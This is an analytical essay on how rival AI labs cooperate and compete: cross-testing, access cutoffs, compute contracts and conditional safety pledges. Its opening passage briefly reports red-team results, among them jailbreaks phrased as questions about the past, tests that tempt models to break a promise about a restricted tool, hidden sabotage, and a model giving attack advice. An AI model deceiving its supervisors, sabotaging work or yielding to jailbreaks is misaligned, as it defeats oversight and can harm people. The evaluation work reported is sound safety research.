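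OpenAI found that Claude was good at following its standing instructions when users tried to override them. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 got perfect scores on a test in which users tried to extract a secret password. Claude was weaker against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, and was most vulnerable to harmful questions rephrased as questions about the past. On factual questions, with web search switched off, Claude refused to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's o3 refused far less often and, on questions about real people, gave more than twice as many fully correct answers, but it also made up more answers.

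OpenAI also ran each model 100 times through each of 13 situations that rewarded deception. In one, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then received a task where the tool would produce a much better result. Across the 13 situations, the two companies' models barely differed.

These results are poor evidence of which company's models are safer, because each company used tests it had developed largely for its own models. Anthropic gave OpenAI's models tools through a text format built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with it in about 6% of conversations. OpenAI had designed most of its deception tests to make its own smaller reasoning models fail. It also checked many of its jailbreak scores by hand and concluded that most of the apparent gap between Claude and its own reasoning models came from mistakes by the automatic grader. These problems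 affect a specific finding, such as GPT-4.1 giving detailed advice on an attack, less than they affect a ranking.

Both companies withheld their most sensitive material. Neither gave the other access to an unreleased model, and the exercise excluded GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in early August. Anthropic's researchers could not run tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning, whereas OpenAI's report quoted passages of Opus 4's reasoning. The companies exchanged results before publication to avoid major misunderstandings, which gave each some warning of what the other would say.

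### Commercial access cut off, safety access kept

Shortly after the tests ended, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's commercial access to Claude. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, which summarises a WIRED report, OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with its own models on coding, creative writing and sensitive subjects such as self-harm. Anthropic objected that OpenAI's technical staff were using Anthropic's coding tools just before the launch of GPT-5. Anthropic's terms, quoted in TechRepublic's *Claude API Controversy*, forbid customers to use Claude to build a competing product or, without Anthropic's express approval, to train a competing model.

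OpenAI replied that companies routinely evaluate each other's systems to measure progress and improve safety, and noted that it had not cut off Anthropic's access in return. Anthropic said it would keep access open for benchmarking and safety evaluations. TechRepublic took this to include OpenAI, but The Decoder reported that Anthropic had not made clear whether OpenAI would still qualify.

The dispute shows how hard it is to distinguish testing a rival's model from learning from it. Anthropic can see OpenAI's traffic and stop it within minutes, but a question about self-harm looks the same whether OpenAI means to publish a safety finding or to improve GPT-5. Anthropic hedged by dealing with OpenAI's safety researchers while keeping the power to shut out the rest of the company.

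The labs kept cooperating after the quarrel, at least long enough to publish both reports about four weeks later. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, said in an interview for *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* (Zeff, 2025) that the two events were unrelated. Nicholas Carlini, who worked on the tests at Anthropic, told Zeff that he wanted OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access and the tests to happen more regularly.

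### A second round that stopped at the contract

OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have published a second set of cross-tests by mid-November 2026, though they came close to arranging one. In September, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that they had discussed a legally binding agreement. Lawyers for both companies had worked on it earlier in the year, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of the article. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data.

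Accounts conflict on whether the talks had ended. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, and Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models* described the negotiations as ongoing. Two days later, Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote that the companies had reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. Ehsan relied on a podcast's summary of other reporting, but the word "neared" in The Information's headline about the deal fits talks that had ended better than talks in progress.

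Ehsan offers three reasons why such deals are unstable. A tester learns where a rival's model is weak, can collect its outputs for distillation, and creates a written record of any danger it finds, which can be used in court if the rival sells the model anyway and someone gets hurt. The first two reasons seem weak for this particular pact, since any customer could already question the models and both sides would have promised not to keep data. The third is stronger because a company that stays out of cross-testing has no such warning on file, so a lawyer might advise against signing even if the researchers on both sides were keen. Nobody involved has publicly confirmed that this happened.

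Some other contact between the labs continued. In September 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said his company had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). For deeper inspection, however, OpenAI turned to organisations that don't sell competing models. In November it signed agreements with four outside evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that, depending on the evaluation, they can see unfinished versions of models, source code and training data. This is far more access than Anthropic had in the 2025 exercise.

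Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes fears at Anthropic and OpenAI that even third-party evaluators working inside one company could carry its secrets to another. Precautions under discussion included having lab employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once.

### Warnings through the Frontier Model Forum

Companies can also share what they learn about attackers without giving each other access to their models. They do this mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and that Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about exploitable flaws, such as a jailbreak that works on several companies' models; threats, such as attempts to break into a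 model or manipulate it; and worrying new capabilities, for example in hacking or biological weapons.

The Forum described these categories but did not publish the contract, so outsiders can't tell who inside a member company may read a warning, whether the sender can stay anonymous, or whether the recipient may use what it learns to improve its own products. The body that banks set up in 1999 to exchange warnings about cyberattacks lets members report an attack without giving their names. A lab would probably want similar protection when it reports a jailbreak that worked on its own model.

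It is also hard to know how much members use the agreement, because the Forum has not published a count of the warnings they exchange. A member could sign, read everyone else's warnings and send none. The others might never notice, since a company that reports nothing may have had nothing to report. In the repeated game described earlier, this kind of cheating could stay hidden for many rounds. But it does little damage, which is probably why the agreement can survive without inspections.

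The clearest reported use of the Forum concerns distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for training their own models. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to members of Congress. In April, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing signs of unauthorised distillation through the Forum, although uncertainty about antitrust law limited how much they shared.

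The companies have good reason to share these signs. A distiller whom Anthropic blocks can open accounts at OpenAI the next day, and may use the same payment details or send the same patterns of requests. If Anthropic shares this information, OpenAI can spot the accounts sooner. This reveals almost nothing about Claude, because the information describes the attacker.

The figures come from the companies making the accusations, and no outsider has checked how many of the exchanges were used for training. The line between heavy use and distillation can also be unclear, as in Anthropic's dispute with OpenAI over benchmarking. The arrangement protects the companies' revenue as well as public safety. A Chinese developer could reasonably see it as three American competitors joining forces to keep it behind, though the three see it as a defence against theft.

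### What Anthropic shared through Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic considered its model Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous to put on general sale. It said the model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. An attacker using the model could find them too. Anthropic therefore offered early access to companies that could repair the software, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

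The partners at launch included Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Cisco, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

Google and Microsoft both develop AI models that compete with Claude. Google could use a rival's strongest model on its own software before the public had access to it. But both companies were investors in Anthropic, and Google supplied it with computing power, so they had reasons to want it to succeed. OpenAI, which had no such stake, was not among the launch partners. A week after the announcement, it offered vetted users a version of its own model for defensive security work.

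Anthropic kept the model's weights, chose the partners, limited the model's use to defence, and could end anyone's access. Partners could not demand that Anthropic delay its next model or share its training methods. In return for accepting these terms, they could fix their software before less careful users got hold of similar tools.

Anthropic gave up some sales by holding the model back, but this is only weak evidence of good intentions, because a company that cared only about profit might have done the same. Selling a powerful hacking tool to everyone would have risked lawsuits and government intervention, whereas a restricted launch brought publicity and influential customers. Glasswing does show that a leading developer can share the benefit of a dangerous capability with competitors without sharing the means to reproduce it.

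### Why this is the easiest kind of cooperation

A partner who cheats in the cross-tests, the Forum or Glasswing can do little harm. In the 2025 exercise, the worst OpenAI could have done with its access to Claude was perhaps to collect outputs for training, which any large customer could have tried. The leader in a given field keeps its lead. A lab that shares a warning and gets nothing back loses a little staff time. Under the stag hunt payoffs used earlier, a company would lose so little by cooperating alone that it needs hardly any trust to begin.

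The partners also face some of the same dangers. A jailbreak that works on one model often works on others, and criminals who exploit a browser flaw hurt Google's customers no matter which company's AI found it. A company can therefore help a competitor against such attackers without putting itself at a disadvantage. This is less true of cross-testing, because an embarrassing result for OpenAI may send customers to Anthropic.

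Finally, either side can stop cooperating immediately. Anthropic can revoke an API key, and a Forum member can stop sending reports. A company is more willing to cooperate with a rival if it can leave at any time than if it must commit for years. But it can also leave when cooperation becomes inconvenient, and the public may not find out for months. The companies did not complete the proposed 2026 pact, which would have made cross-testing harder to abandon.

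### The charge of cheap publicity

A sceptic could say that this cooperation is easy publicity that constrains no one. On this view, a company publishes a friendly report about its rival's models, both look responsible, and each goes on building what it already planned.

The 2025 exercise gives the sceptic a good deal of support. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 improved on sycophancy, hallucination and resistance to misuse, but it launched the model only weeks after the tests, too soon for the results to have shaped it much. OpenAI also said that Anthropic's findings generally matched its existing research priorities. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.1 after the exercise, and Bowman and colleagues reported significant progress on misuse and moderate progress on sycophancy, but they did not claim that the exercise had caused it. Neither company delayed a release because of what its rival found, or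 agreed to do so in future.

The labs' tests may have changed more than their models. OpenAI saw how its models behaved in situations its own testing had not emphasised, such as whistleblowing, and concluded that shared test software would make later rounds easier. Anthropic's researchers said they had found ways to improve their own evaluations through the work, but they expected closely coordinated exercises to remain a small part of their safety testing because these take a lot of organising. They thought publishing test materials for anyone to use would reach more developers.

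The public also learned things that the companies had less reason to advertise. Anthropic published evidence that two widely used OpenAI models would help plan attacks under some conditions, and that Claude was better than OpenAI's models at hidden sabotage in Anthropic's tests. If Anthropic had wanted only publicity, it would probably have left out the second finding. Project Glasswing went further because Anthropic withheld a product from general sale, though it did so voluntarily and decided for how long. There is too little public evidence to judge the Forum's agreement.

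Cross-testing would constrain companies more if rivals could test models before release and raise the alarm. La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos* reported that Musk proposed this in September 2026 for his company xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese developers. He argued that problems would be much more likely to come to light if competitors checked one another's models. According to Ehsan, he also said that releasing a model after such a warning would bring enormous liability, which would give companies a reason to heed it. By Musk's own account, none of the rival labs had accepted.

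## Rivals that sell each other computing power and model access

Competing AI companies pay each other far more for computing power than they spend on joint safety work. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on capacity from Elon Musk's company SpaceX, whose Grok models compete with Claude. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier and one of its owners, also builds models that compete with OpenAI's. A supplier that cut off a rival's access to chips could cripple it within days, while a lab that withdraws from a cross-test does its partner little harm.

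### Why competitors buy from each other

A frontier developer needs hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, plus power and cooling, and few companies can supply that much. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out capacity through their cloud businesses, and SpaceX joined them after it absorbed Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026. All four also train their own models. OpenAI and Anthropic started without their own data centres, so most of the large suppliers available to them are also competitors.

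The owners sell to competitors because chips lose value quickly and an idle one earns nothing. Refusing would also achieve little, since the competitor could probably rent from somebody else after a delay. (A government that controls chip exports is in a stronger position, because it can bind all of its country's suppliers at once.)

A customer notices immediately if a supplier cuts its capacity, but other kinds of cheating are harder to see. In its filing to go public, Anthropic warned that big cloud providers might favour their own models in pricing, placement or access to computing power, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. If a cloud company gave its own researchers the newest chips a few months early, an outside customer might mistake the delay for an ordinary shortage.

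Labs also sell access to their models, often to makers of software such as coding tools. Buyers can then train their own models on the outputs, a practice called distillation. Renting out chips doesn't carry this risk because it reveals nothing about the owner's models.

### How Microsoft and OpenAI prepared to do without each other

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, with $1 billion, and for years OpenAI used only Microsoft's cloud, Azure. In return for its investment, Microsoft got a licence to OpenAI's technology and a share of its revenue. The licence did not cover artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms humans at most economically useful work, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built it. This escape clause meant that OpenAI could, in principle, have ended Microsoft's access to its best models by declaring that it had built AGI.

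As OpenAI's need for chips grew, Microsoft let it buy from other companies, such as Oracle, provided that Microsoft had first option on the business. After months of negotiation, the two agreed new terms in October 2025, when OpenAI became a more conventional for-profit company:

- Microsoft got a 27% stake in OpenAI, worth about $135 billion, according to Fortune (2025).
- OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its first option, as *Microsoft to Get 27% of OpenAI, Access to AI Models Until 2032* reported.
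- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products now run through 2032 and include models built after AGI, according to Microsoft (2025).
- Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods end in 2030, or sooner if AGI comes first, in Lockwood's summary of the terms.
- If OpenAI declares AGI, an independent panel of experts has to confirm it. Microsoft then stops receiving a share of OpenAI's revenue.

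OpenAI could no longer trigger the escape clause by itself. Both companies had a financial stake in that decision, so they gave it to a panel of outsiders.

Microsoft and OpenAI continued to hedge against depending on each other. Microsoft had kept the exclusive right to offer OpenAI's API on its cloud until AGI, but this exclusivity soon weakened. In February 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would use 2 gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips, and that Amazon would offer its cloud customers a service for building AI agents on OpenAI's models. Amazon also became the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing teams of agents. By August, developers could reach OpenAI's models through Amazon's Bedrock service as well as through Azure, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. OpenAI had also signed a contract with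 Oracle that press reports valued at $300 billion, and it rented capacity from Google, a direct competitor.

Microsoft was reducing its own dependence on OpenAI. By October 2025 it was using either OpenAI's or Anthropic's models in its Copilot products while it developed its own. Its new terms with OpenAI also left it free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. The next month Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of Azure capacity, and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. In November 2026 a headline in Yicai's *OpenAI与SpaceX合作 旗下模型将登陆Grok Build* (2026) described Microsoft as launching its own models in a direct challenge to OpenAI and Anthropic.

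The partnership has survived all this, probably because both sides still gain a great deal from it. About 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue, the direct cost of serving its customers, went to Microsoft in the accounts that Cape Fear Advisors examined in the financial newsletter *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Microsoft's stake also gains value when OpenAI grows on another company's chips. The stake is a less alarming hedge than the leader's reserve of computing power in the stag hunt, because it softens Microsoft's loss if OpenAI leaves but doesn't make OpenAI worse off if Microsoft leaves.

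### Anthropic's investors and suppliers

Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024. Google owned about 14% of Anthropic in early 2025, under terms that capped the stake at 15% and gave Google no votes. Amazon also holds non-voting stock, and in one quarter it reported a $12.3 billion gain, mainly from that stock, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Both companies profit when Anthropic does well, but neither can use votes to make Anthropic drop a product that competes with their own models.

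The two are also among its main suppliers. The table combines figures from Anthropic's filing, as reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (Hindustan Times, 2026), with capacity estimates from the investment firm InterCapital. It also includes the Azure deal above.

| Supplier | Its own models | What Anthropic agreed to buy | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nova | At least $110.0 billion of services, with up to 5 gigawatts of capacity | May 2026 to April 2036 |
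| Google, with the chip company Broadcom | Gemini | About 3.5 gigawatts, price undisclosed | 2027 to 2031 |
| Microsoft | MAI | $30 billion of Azure capacity | Announced November 2025 |
| SpaceX | Grok | Up to $120.5 billion of capacity on Nvidia chips | Into 2029 |

Anthropic spreads its work across Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's chips so that it doesn't depend on any one supplier. If one raised its prices or cut capacity, Anthropic could keep working, though more slowly. It has also begun leasing chips directly and placing them in data centres that other firms run for it, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026).

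This security comes with large fixed spending commitments. By November 2026 Anthropic had disclosed about $900.9 billion of them, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Its customers mostly pay for what they use and can leave at any time. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, called this mismatch a threat to the company's profit margins if demand slows.

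### Renting from SpaceX

In February 2026 Musk wrote that Anthropic's AI hated several groups of people, and called this "misanthropic and evil". On 6 May Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips.

SpaceX had capacity to spare partly because it had struggled to use Colossus 1 for Grok. According to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), which relied on a Bloomberg report, slow connections and mismatched chips made the site hard to link with SpaceX's other data centres. But Anthropic also got capacity at Colossus II, according to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026). Grok 5 was training there at the time, so the two companies were sharing a site.

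The terms changed twice within six months. According to the May filing, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, nearly $45 billion in all, and either side could leave on 90 days' notice. Later that month Musk called the deal a 180-day lease and said that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term. According to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*, he promised Anthropic a reasonable way out but added that "we might need it back at some point". In its June prospectus, SpaceX explained that neither side could give notice in the first three months.

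By October the deal was much bigger and harder to leave. In *Anthropic and SpaceX*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared the two companies' filings and found that the monthly fee would reach about $3.1 billion once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. Neither company can give notice on one agreement before January 2027, or on the other before March 2027. After those dates, each company can end either agreement with 90 days' notice.

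The $120.5 billion total is therefore a maximum. If one side gave notice as soon as it could, both agreements would end by about the middle of 2027. Seven months at the full rate, from December to June, would come to about $22 billion.

Both companies would find it hard to leave that quickly. An unnamed customer, whom Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, reports that Anthropic's revenue that quarter was $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month. At the full rate, Anthropic would pay SpaceX more than half of that.

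SpaceX told the US Securities and Exchange Commission in June that it could easily move Anthropic's capacity to other customers or use it for its own models, because frontier computing power was so scarce. Another customer, the start-up Reflection, agreed to pay $150 million a month through 2029 and can also leave on 90 days' notice after three months, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026). But Reflection pays less than a twentieth of what Anthropic will. In November Musk said Anthropic had told him it would most likely want another 10 gigawatts, about four and a half times the capacity SpaceX aimed to have in October 2026, as IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026) reported. Anthropic had not announced such an order.

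### Anthropic and Windsurf

Model access has proved easier to withdraw than computing power. In spring 2025 news outlets reported that OpenAI was buying Windsurf, a company whose coding tool relied heavily on Claude, for about $3 billion. In early June Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said Anthropic had cut nearly all of its direct access to several Claude models with less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, explained that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to keep it for customers who would stay.

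Anthropic restricted Windsurf's access to Claude because it expected OpenAI to buy the company. OpenAI did not own Windsurf yet, and Windsurf had not broken any publicly known rule. Windsurf could still buy some Claude capacity through other companies, but programmers who wanted dependable access had a reason to switch to a competing tool.

OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through in July 2025. According to press reports, one reason was OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, which would have given Microsoft a claim on Windsurf's technology. Google then hired Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, and other staff, and the start-up Cognition bought the rest of the company. Anthropic restored Windsurf's access to its models once the company had a neutral owner.

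### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor, another coding tool, went through something similar on a larger scale. In April 2026 SpaceX obtained an option to buy Cursor's parent company for $60 billion or pay a $10 billion break-up fee, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout*. The purchase closed on 14 August. Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would not provide future models, including Astra.

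OpenAI gave its reasons in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*. It said Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and it pointed to Musk's admission under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. Under cross-examination in his own lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk had acknowledged that xAI trained models on OpenAI's outputs. OpenAI's contract with Cursor allowed cancellation for a limited time after a change of owner, so OpenAI might have lost that right if it had waited to see how SpaceX behaved.

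In repeated-game terms, the problem was slow detection. If SpaceX trained a model on OpenAI's outputs, OpenAI might not find out for a long time. The clearest public evidence against xAI came from Musk himself. A seller that can't detect cheating quickly has to rely more on the buyer's reputation, and OpenAI thought Musk's was poor.

But OpenAI had little leverage over Cursor. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI's models served about 5% of its traffic. Developers could still use those models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly with their own API keys. Musk said he couldn't care less. Anthropic promised to increase the computing power behind Claude in Cursor, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026).

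When 12 November came, OpenAI extended the access instead of cutting it off, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, according to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026). SpaceX had by then renamed the tool Grok Build, and the tool got the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, which OpenAI had earlier refused to supply.

OpenAI said the agreement strengthened protections around the use of its models and their outputs, and that technical work by both companies had made it possible. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reported that neither company disclosed the financial terms. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* noted that almost nothing is known about the protections. It also repeated TechCrunch's unconfirmed guesses that OpenAI may have wanted the revenue before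 going public, and that SpaceX may hope to rent data centres to OpenAI as it does to Anthropic.

### What kept supply going

Both withdrawals came after a competitor bought, or was expected to buy, the customer. A change of owner matters more to a seller of models than to a seller of chips, because the new owner can learn from a model's outputs. A customer can also become a competitor without being sold, as Anthropic believed OpenAI had before it revoked OpenAI's commercial access in 2025.

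Anthropic cut off the coding tool Windsurf before OpenAI had bought it, but promised more capacity to Cursor, another coding tool, after SpaceX had bought it. OpenAI was perhaps Anthropic's closest competitor and sold it nothing it needed, whereas SpaceX supplied it with computing power under a contract that SpaceX could cancel within months. Cursor was also a big Claude customer. Anthropic has not said that its dependence on SpaceX influenced the decision, but it had good reason to avoid a dispute with the company.

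Contract length seems to matter less than one might expect. Amazon's contract runs for ten years and SpaceX's could end in 2027, yet SpaceX and Anthropic keep enlarging theirs. Both have come to need the deal, and after the first months each had evidence that the other would deliver or pay as agreed. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's laboratory experiments, players also cooperated more when they had more to gain from future rounds.

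Having other possible buyers makes SpaceX more willing to build for Anthropic, because it is less likely to be left with empty data centres. But a supplier that can easily replace a customer can also threaten more credibly to leave. The chip shortage currently gives SpaceX this advantage, though few buyers could take over a tenancy as large as Anthropic's.

These relationships are young. Their hardest test would come if a supplier's own model were so close to its customer's that cutting the customer off would decide who leads, and none has faced that yet. Musk has already described a milder test, a shortage severe enough that SpaceX wants its chips back.

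### Do the deals carry safety terms?

Sellers of models attach conditions more often than sellers of computing power. OpenAI said it normally uses custom contracts with partners as large as SpaceX to enforce its terms of service and provide for "safety at scale". It cited its responsibility for Astra, a model with dangerous hacking abilities, when it gave notice to Cursor. The December agreement also has protections, but their text is secret, so outsiders can't tell how much they prevent distillation or harm to the public.

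The October 2025 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI refers to "appropriate safety guardrails" on Microsoft's rights to models built after AGI, but the companies did not publicly define them. The agreement also limits the computing power Microsoft can use if it builds models towards AGI with OpenAI's technology before anyone declares AGI. The companies described this limit as significantly larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the day, so it did not restrict anything Microsoft was then likely to do. The limit's purpose was probably commercial, but it shows that two competitors can agree by contract to cap the computing power used in training.

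The terms that SpaceX and Anthropic have disclosed for Colossus cover price, capacity and notice. They don't make the supply of chips depend on safety tests or on a pause after an accident. The published summaries of Anthropic's other supply contracts don't mention such a condition either, though the full contracts may contain undisclosed terms.

These contracts could even make slowing down harder. If Anthropic stopped training for three months to deal with a safety problem, it would still owe SpaceX about $9.3 billion at the full rate. It could recover some of that by using many of the idle chips to serve customers, but it would also have to pay its other suppliers. A lab that expected to pause would do better to negotiate the right to defer capacity before signing.

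## Safety pledges that lapse when a competitor does not follow

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed part of their own work for safety, although their competitors had not agreed to do the same. Their written safety policies are much more guarded. The large labs mostly promise restraint only under certain conditions, many of which concern what competitors do. An escape clause is a term that releases a party from its pledge when such a condition is met.

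### The wording of the clauses

The earliest of these promises is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which pledges that the company will stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that nears AGI first and will help it instead. OpenAI feared that a late race would leave no time for safety work, and it suggested a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. Unlike the later policies, which release a company from its commitments because of a rival's conduct, the Charter requires OpenAI to hold back when a rival gets close to AGI. But OpenAI itself decides whether a rival is close enough and shares its values, and it does not appear to have declared that any rival qualified.

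In April 2025, OpenAI added an escape clause to its *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on handling dangerous capabilities. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first conclude that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The clause may change, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported in August 2026 that the company planned new rules.

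The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* was vaguer. It called its precautions recommendations for the whole industry, because they protect society only if every relevant developer takes them, and added that the company's own adoption may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. It did not name an event that would release the company from the precautions, or promise to tell anyone if the company stopped taking them.

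Anthropic once had the strictest pledge. Until February 2026 it promised not to train or deploy models unless it had adequate safeguards in place. Version 3 of its policy removed that promise. The text that took effect on 8 July 2026, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), contains three commitments that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
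- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make strong arguments of that kind, it will delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.
- If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay anything.

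These commitments do not cover the most likely case, in which several labs are close together and at least one has weak safeguards. In that case, Anthropic does not promise to delay, although it says it would strongly consider doing so. Anthropic (2026) had already clarified in April that it can pause whenever it thinks fit.

Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has a significant lead, and has not said how many months ahead would count as one. But if it decides to go ahead largely because rivals' models pose similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to publish how its models and precautions compare with competitors', with some redactions.

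A model is highly capable, in this sense, if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. One way to cross it is for AI to improve as much in one year as it otherwise would have in two, probably because AI is doing the research. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reported that on 2 November Anthropic told investors it might imminently meet the threshold and was considering changes to the policy. Three days later METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an outside review that found capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the threshold seemed to have been crossed already, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

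On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes its explanation that it had relied on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. Anthropic may soon have a highly capable model, but its pledge to delay applies only if there is also clear evidence that no other developer will. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, the pledge will almost never apply.

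### Why Anthropic dropped the unconditional pledge

Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. It says that if it paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful labs would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It concedes in the same policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

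A less obvious argument, made in GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, is that the old policy could discourage honesty. Declaring that a model had reached a dangerous threshold could force Anthropic to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop work. This gave the company a reason not to make the declaration, which could mislead the public about the risk. The November announcement fits this argument, though Anthropic was also about to sell shares and had legal reasons to disclose risks to investors.

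Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He accepts that the company let people think it was binding itself to pause, as some readers did. One commenter on the post's LessWrong copy pointed to an earlier essay on such commitments, with a promise to delay if safeguards were not ready. The commenter thought it would be strange to read that promise as having an unstated exception for cases where others did not delay.

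The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic with announcing the change in advance but says the company broke promises people had relied on, making later coordination harder between labs and with governments. This seems right even if the old pledge was a mistake, because a rival deciding whether to match Anthropic's next promise now knows that Anthropic revised the last one under competitive pressure.

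### Pledges that wait for each other

A conditional pledge can still encourage cooperation. In tit for tat, a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. The other player soon learns that its restraint will be matched and that cheating will bring retaliation. A lab could do the same by pausing first and staying paused as long as its rivals also held back.

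The clauses in company policies mostly don't commit the company to acting first. Suppose two labs each promise to pause once the other has paused. They keep their promises if both pause, but also if neither ever does, so the promises alone don't get either lab to pause.

Waiting becomes more likely as the number of labs grows. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' precautions applies only if every competitor with highly capable models has strong precautions. If there are four such competitors and each independently has an 80% chance of qualifying, the chance that all four qualify is about 41%. One lab without strong precautions would release Anthropic from this commitment, even if the other three qualified. Anthropic would also need strong evidence of each competitor's precautions, which labs don't normally share with their rivals.

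OpenAI's 2025 clause raises a different problem. It requires OpenAI to stay more protective than the lab whose release triggered it, but if several companies adopted the same rule, the least careful lab's safeguards would determine how far the others could relax theirs. OpenAI must also show that the overall risk does not rise, which would prevent some of this relaxation if OpenAI assessed the risk honestly and other companies accepted the same duty.

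### Why a pause that depends on leading does not slow the followers

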